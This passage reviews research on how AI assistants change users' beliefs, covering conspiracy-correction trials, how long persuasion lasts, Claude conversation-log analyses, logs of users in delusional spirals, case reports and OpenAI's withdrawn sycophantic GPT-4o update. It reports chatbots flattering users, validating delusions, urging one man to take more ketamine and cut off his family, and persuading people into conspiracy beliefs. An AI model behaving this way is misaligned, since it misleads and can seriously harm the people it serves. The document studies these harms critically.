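*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Science*, 2024) is the best-known study in which an assistant made beliefs more accurate. About 2,200 people each described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. A chatbot then answered that evidence point by point over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was undiminished two months later.

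*Just the Facts* (2026), which replicates the experiment and varies its components one at a time, points out that participants first rated their belief after explaining their evidence. Explaining a belief can expose gaps in it, so the timing of the first rating may affect both that rating and the measured change. The timing doesn't affect a comparison with a control group that explained its evidence in the same way.

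A lasting correction may not require an assistant. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compared an AI dialogue about a common misconception with a textbook passage and with an AI conversation on a neutral subject. The neutral group still believed the misconception most strongly after both ten days and two months. The difference between the AI dialogue and the textbook narrowed somewhat over this time.

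Language models have also persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, according to a 2026 preprint by Costello and others that Hackenburg and colleagues cite. Conversation alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a user's beliefs become more accurate, and the lasting improvement in the 2024 study depended on the assistant being instructed to use sound evidence.

### How long a changed belief lasts

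Follow-up studies have produced conflicting results on whether the effects of a conversation last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after 5 to 10 months. Among the 2,782 who rated the proposals again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new donation. By contrast, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that shifts in moral judgment persisted and grew over two weeks.

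| What the assistant changed | Time since the conversation | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Moral judgments | 2 weeks | All of the shift, and more |
| Conspiracy beliefs | 2 months | All of the shift |
| Attitudes to policies | 5 to 10 months | About a seventh |
| Donations | About 4.5 months | Nothing detectable |

The studies differ in too many ways to show which difference matters. One difference is the time span, ten months versus two weeks. People may also remember an answer to their own evidence for a conspiracy theory better than a long list of claims about a policy they had hardly thought about.

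Neither plain averaging nor Bayes' rule predicts that a shift will fade by itself. The shifts in policy attitudes did fade, which fits models in which people are pulled back towards their initial views, such as those of Friedkin and Johnsen and of Ghosh and colleagues. But participants also had months of ordinary news and conversation, and a Bayesian who had heard only one side could have moved back towards her old view after hearing the other. The growth in the moral shifts fits neither averaging nor accumulating evidence, unless people kept thinking about the arguments or found new ones.

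### One long conversation and many short ones

Within one conversation, further claims seem to add less and less. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI that made about 12 claims shifted attitudes by about 10 points, and one that made 37 shifted them by only about 14. This pattern is consistent with averaging, or with users realising that claims from one source overlap. It isn't consistent with users treating every claim as independent evidence of the same strength, unless their attitudes are already near the end of the scale. The two AIs also differed in the length and speed of their messages, so the number of claims may not be the only cause.

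Glickman and Sharot found the opposite pattern over many short rounds in a single session. Hardly any bias appeared in the first fifty rounds with the program, but it built up over the next 250, so a single exposure would have shown almost none.

Days or weeks pass between Ruth's questions, so the effect of repetition depends on how much of each shift remains by the next conversation. Suppose Anna's agreement with a policy starts at 50 out of 100 and her assistant argues for 100 once a week. The first conversation shifts her by 13 points, a reliance weight of 0.26, and a seventh of that shift would remain after ten months without further contact. If the shift fades at a steady rate, she loses only about 5% of it each week, and her agreement after the tenth conversation is about 93. If almost all of the fading happens within days and the rest of the shift is permanent, her agreement is only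 in the low seventies. The existing follow-up after 5 to 10 months is compatible with either pattern.

Hackenburg and colleagues name repeated conversations as a topic for future work. Two trials have followed people who used an assistant repeatedly over about a month, but neither measured how belief in a single claim changed from one conversation to the next.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) had people discuss possible misinformation with an AI over several sessions. The AI helped them during the sessions, but they didn't become lastingly better at recognising misinformation on their own. Agreement with the AI, as measured from the conversations, rose from 21% or 23% at the start (the paper gives both figures) to 28.5% in the fourth week, while people's independent reasoning stayed at about 7%. The rise might mean that people gave the AI's views more weight as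 they used it, or that the AI got better at saying things they agreed with, but the conversations alone don't show which.

In the second trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), researchers assigned participants to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They also asked participants whether they would turn to an AI or a person in various situations. Regular use shifted these preferences towards AI support, even among people who had not chosen it. This result doesn't show whether participants believed the assistant's claims, but people who turn to an assistant more often give it more chances to influence them.

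### Remedies that researchers have tested

The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that Cheng and colleagues tried telling participants that a response came from an AI, and also tried giving it a neutral, machine-like tone. Neither reduced the effect of affirmation. In ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*, Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, explains that the effect depended on what the AI told people about their actions. This agrees with the finding by Rathje and colleagues that one-sided facts, not flattery, made political views more extreme. Removing an assistant's compliments without changing its choice of facts would probably not solve the problem.

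Reports conflict on whether a chatbot that disagrees with people moderates their views. Rathje and colleagues state in their abstract that challenging chatbots made people's views less extreme and less certain, but Futurism reports no such reduction compared with the control group. These could both be true if the abstract refers to a different comparison, or if the results changed between versions of the preprint. People preferred the chatbot that agreed with them, so many users would probably avoid one that argued.

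The number task suggests that random examples are more useful than disagreement. Contradicting examples lowered people's confidence, but only 14.1% of the participants who saw them found the rule, about half the share among those who saw random examples. A contradicting assistant still chooses its examples according to the user's guess, so she sees a selected sample, whereas random examples don't depend on her guess. Ruth could apply this by asking what trials of magnesium have found, without mentioning her two good nights or asking the assistant to argue against the tablets. No experiment here tested whether rewording a question this way works with an ordinary assistant.

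In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, limiting the length and speed of messages made the AI about a third less persuasive. Such limits would presumably weaken good arguments as much as bad ones. Greater accuracy helped in the moving-dots experiment, where people who used the accurate algorithm made better judgments of their own.

The averaging models suggest that a second source would help most, but this remains largely untested because these experiments usually gave each participant one assistant at a time. The closest comparison is the textbook in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, but participants read it instead of talking to the assistant about the misconception, so it wasn't a check on what the assistant had told them.

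## Evidence from real use: conversation logs and case reports

Experiments show that an agreeable assistant can distort a belief, but they can't show how often this happens in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such distortion in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

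### One and a half million conversations

The researchers rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality. They also rated whether users handed over moral judgments or personal decisions. To protect privacy, AI models did the reading, in four steps:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, discarded conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones.
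2. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Mild meant that the assistant had flattered the user or let a small error pass, moderate that it had validated a questionable belief, and severe that it had confirmed a delusion or made something up.
3. If the rating was moderate or severe, Opus looked for signs that the user had adopted the distorted belief, such as acting on it.
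4. Opus summarised what had happened, and software grouped similar summaries together.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300), and signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% (about one in 2,100). Sharma and colleagues calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential daily. One person with a lasting delusion could account for many of these conversations.

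Both rates depend heavily on how often the classifier is wrong. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but a program that always answered "mild" would also be within one level on every conversation that wasn't severe. Severe cases are so rare that if Opus rated just one in 2,000 harmless conversations severe, about two-thirds of the severe ratings would be false alarms. Other errors make the rates too low. The first step missed more than a tenth of the relevant conversations, and a classifier can't detect a user who comes to believe something false but never shows it in the conversation.

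The risk also varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe rating for beliefs, moral judgments or decisions, as did about 5% of those about health. Software development accounted for about 40% of all conversations, and less than 1% of those had such a rating.

### How the distorted beliefs grew

In the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, the assistant most often validated what the user already believed. The next most common problem was false precision, such as confidently giving a figure for something nobody could know. The assistant rarely invented facts. Preventing it from doing so would therefore probably leave the main problem in place, since it can agree with a belief without offering any evidence.

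Users usually asked for validation and built on it, and seldom tested their belief against anything else. In most cases the distortion grew as the conversation went on. One group of summaries describes people who believed they had a cosmic mission or divine identity. They treated each validation as independent confirmation, and often cited agreement from other AI platforms as further evidence. This looks like correlation neglect outside the laboratory. But the summaries don't measure how common this mistake is, because an AI model wrote them and the researchers found that they were not always faithful to the conversations.

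Another group of summaries covers about 50 cases in which users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. Some ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements because of it, and most still expressed the belief afterwards.

Among conversations with at least moderate potential for harm, actual harm was more common when the user treated the assistant as an authority or was strongly attached to it. In the averaging model, such a user would have a high reliance weight. However, Opus judged both the attachment and the harm from the same text, so one judgment may have influenced the other.

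### How users rated these conversations, and what changed over a year

Sharma and colleagues applied the same classification to more than 500,000 interactions that Claude's users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to interactions with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, and to those in which they showed signs of having adopted one. Approval was well below average when users had acted against their own values, partly because the classifier looked for expressions of regret as one sign of this. The contrast suggests that people can regret an action without noticing that they have come to believe something false.

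These results fit the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which people preferred an assistant that took their side. But the ratings don't show how the same users would have responded to a more careful answer.

In the rated interactions, moderate or severe ratings became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual harm rose in the summer and fell towards the end of the period. A shift towards personal subjects can't fully explain the rise, because the rate also increased within those subjects.

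The rise came around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it took several months, so the new models are unlikely to be the only cause. Users may have become more willing to confide in an assistant. The people who leave ratings may also have changed. If newer models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people will leave ratings to complain about them, and personal conversations will make up more of the sample even if they are no more common overall.

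### The logs of nineteen people with delusions

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied a much smaller group in far more detail. They collected 391,562 messages from 19 people whose use of a chatbot had, by their own or their families' account, harmed them psychologically. Some answered a public call for volunteers, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people in this position. One of the 19 died by suicide. About half the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved the idea that the AI was conscious.

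The researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. The study therefore can't show how common delusions are, or what distinguishes the people it studied from equally heavy chatbot users who came to no harm.

An AI model labelled every message using 28 categories. It classed 15.5% of the users' messages as delusional and found sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages (the paper also gives a figure of more than 80%). The chatbots attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. The model agreed with the majority of human raters on 77.9% of the 560 labels checked.

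Conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as they otherwise did. Affection may keep people talking, or people who talk for a long time may become affectionate.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* uses logs from the same group to estimate how each message affects later ones. In its model, every message that endorses a delusion adds to the log odds that later messages will too, and this influence fades at a constant rate. The user and the chatbot can each influence themselves and the other, so there are four influences. The table gives the estimates as multipliers of the odds, assuming that the influence has faded by one step when the next message arrives. The table counts only messages from the party being influenced.

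| Influence | Half-life in messages | Odds at the next message | Odds at the third message |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.46 | × 3.5 | × 1.1 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.81 | × 1.7 | × 1.1 |
| User on herself | 2.40 | × 2.1 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on itself | 2.52 | × 2.6 | × 1.7 |

A user's delusional message had the largest immediate effect on what the chatbot said next, but the chatbot's own earlier messages had the most lasting effect. Averaged over all the messages, the chatbot's influence on itself was nearly three times as large as its influence on the user, the user's influence on it, or the user's influence on themselves. So a chatbot's answers within one conversation tend to share an error.

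Of the log studies described here, this one comes closest to estimating how users respond to an assistant, but it predicts messages, not beliefs. A user who is certain she has discovered a new law of physics may still ask for a dinner recipe, and that message would count as free of delusion. The short half-lives may therefore partly reflect how quickly people change the subject. They are not evidence that beliefs fade by themselves, as they do in the model of Ghosh and colleagues.

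The labels contain errors too, since human raters disagreed with about a third of the AI's "delusional" labels for user messages. The model tests whether a chatbot's messages help predict the user's next ones, which doesn't prove that the chatbots caused the delusions. A chatbot's messages could predict a user's without influencing her, for example if she was already convinced and asked leading questions before stating the delusion openly. An experiment could separate these explanations, but deliberately inducing delusions would be unethical.

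### Case reports

Case reports are weaker evidence than logs because they often depend on what people remember and what journalists decide to publish. But they can describe a person's life before and after the conversations.

The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin of King's College London and colleagues reviewed 17 cases in the preprint *Delusions by design?*, which The Independent says came from news reports and online forums. According to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, people commonly believed that they had discovered the true nature of reality, believed that the AI was conscious or divine, or formed a romantic or other attachment to it. They had clear delusions but none of the hallucinations or disordered thinking that would suggest a chronic illness such as schizophrenia. A later study by Morrin used 20 media reports, according to DIGIT.

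Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 count by the Human Line Project of almost 300 cases, and say that serious cases have been linked to at least 14 deaths. This count can rise because more people are harmed or because more people hear about the project. It also can't be converted into a rate, because nobody knows how many people never came forward.

Some of these people might have developed delusions anyway. If one person in 10,000 did so each year for unrelated reasons, a billion users would include 100,000 such people each year, and many would probably discuss their beliefs with an assistant. Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist quoted by Scientific American, thinks AI can start a delusional spiral but doesn't create the biological conditions that make someone prone to delusions. Moore and colleagues mention a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients whom chatbot use may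 have harmed, but these people were already in contact with psychiatric services.

The sources also overlap. The two log studies draw on the same 19 people. Some of them came through the Human Line Project, some have appeared in the press, and researchers have interviewed many of them. Counting each source as separate confirmation would be correlation neglect.

### Two men who suspected flattery

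Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Chandra and colleagues recount that within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe and had to free his mind from it. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. He survived. Ketamine can alter a person's sense of reality, so the conversations may not have been the only cause of his beliefs.

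Delusional spirals seem to often begin with ordinary chatbot use. Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* describes interviews with nine people who had been through such spirals. More than half of them first used a chatbot for practical tasks.

Allan Brooks came to believe that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Transcripts show that Brooks and another man eventually suspected their chatbots of sycophancy, but their false beliefs kept growing stronger. This is surprising because awareness of sycophancy strongly protects users in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues.

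The suspicion may have come too late. In those simulations, twelve agreements in a row raise a naive user's confidence from 50% to 99%. If she then learnt that the assistant's sycophancy rate was 0.8, she should, by Bayes' rule, reconsider all twelve answers and lower her confidence to 63%. But a user who remembers her conclusion and not how she reached it can only discount future answers, so her confidence stays at 99%. Nobody has tested whether this happened to Torres or Brooks.

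People may also notice flattery without distrusting it. Chandra and colleagues cite several studies in which some people became more sceptical when they detected sycophancy, while others considered it valid or even desirable.

Brooks eventually gave up his belief. According to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, he then demanded an explanation from the chatbot, which told him that it put keeping users engaged above everything else. A chatbot's account of its own design is weak evidence, and this one came from the same chatbot that had misled him. Brooks now moderates support meetings and is suing OpenAI.

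### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Unlike these cases, OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o involved a change to one source that a very large number of people used. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

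The episode was unplanned but had some features of a good experiment. Users hadn't chosen the new version, OpenAI hadn't announced it in advance, and the company reversed the change within days. If someone had recorded users' beliefs before, during and after the update, comparing them could have shown whether the more sycophantic answers affected those beliefs.

OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it first tried the update on a small number of users. Judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how they used ChatGPT, they seemed to like the new version. Most of OpenAI's other tests also looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. Neither of the company's two accounts gives a sycophancy rate for either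 version, or any measure of what users believed.

The episode therefore shows that users may approve of a more sycophantic assistant, and that one company's mistake can reach hundreds of millions of people within two days. It doesn't show how many of them changed their minds. A few days may not have been enough to change most people's beliefs much. An averaging user with a reliance weight of 0.1 who asked about the same subject three times would have moved about 27% of the way from her original view to the assistant's.

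Restoring the old version didn't end sycophancy either. Moore and colleagues also found it in conversations with GPT-5, which OpenAI released later that year.

### What a log study would need to measure

To estimate a user's updating rule, researchers would need to know what she believed before and after each answer. Neither the logs described here nor the WildChat logs contain this information. Suppose Ruth starts out 50% sure that magnesium works, and her assistant gives the same "yes" each time she asks. Her belief could develop in at least three ways:

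| How Ruth updates | After 1 answer | After 2 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that the assistant is repeating itself | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Averages, with a reliance weight of one third and an assistant at 80% | 60% | 67% | 74% |
| Treats each answer as independent, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 | 60% | 69% | 84% |

The log could contain the same questions and answers in all three cases. Even if she reported her beliefs, researchers would need several reports to distinguish the last two rules, because their predictions differ by only two points after the second answer.

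Asking for these reports could itself affect her beliefs. In the studies that Ye and colleagues combined, repetition had less effect on people who had judged a statement's truth when they first saw it. Researchers could check for such an effect by asking some randomly chosen users after every answer and others only at the end.

Researchers would also need to know how informative the assistant's answers are. They could repeatedly ask the same version of the assistant questions with known answers, with and without a user's opinion in the question. This would let them estimate the likelihood ratio of an answer, how correlated the errors in repeated answers are, and how often the assistant changes its answer to match the user's opinion. They would have to repeat the test whenever the company changed the model.

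Companies could separate the assistant's effect from that of users' existing beliefs and previous illnesses by randomly assigning people to different versions, as they often do when testing updates, and asking about beliefs as well as satisfaction.

Finally, researchers would have to follow the same people across conversations, with their consent, and ask them what they had learnt elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so Ruth's questions about magnesium would have looked like several unrelated and probably harmless exchanges.
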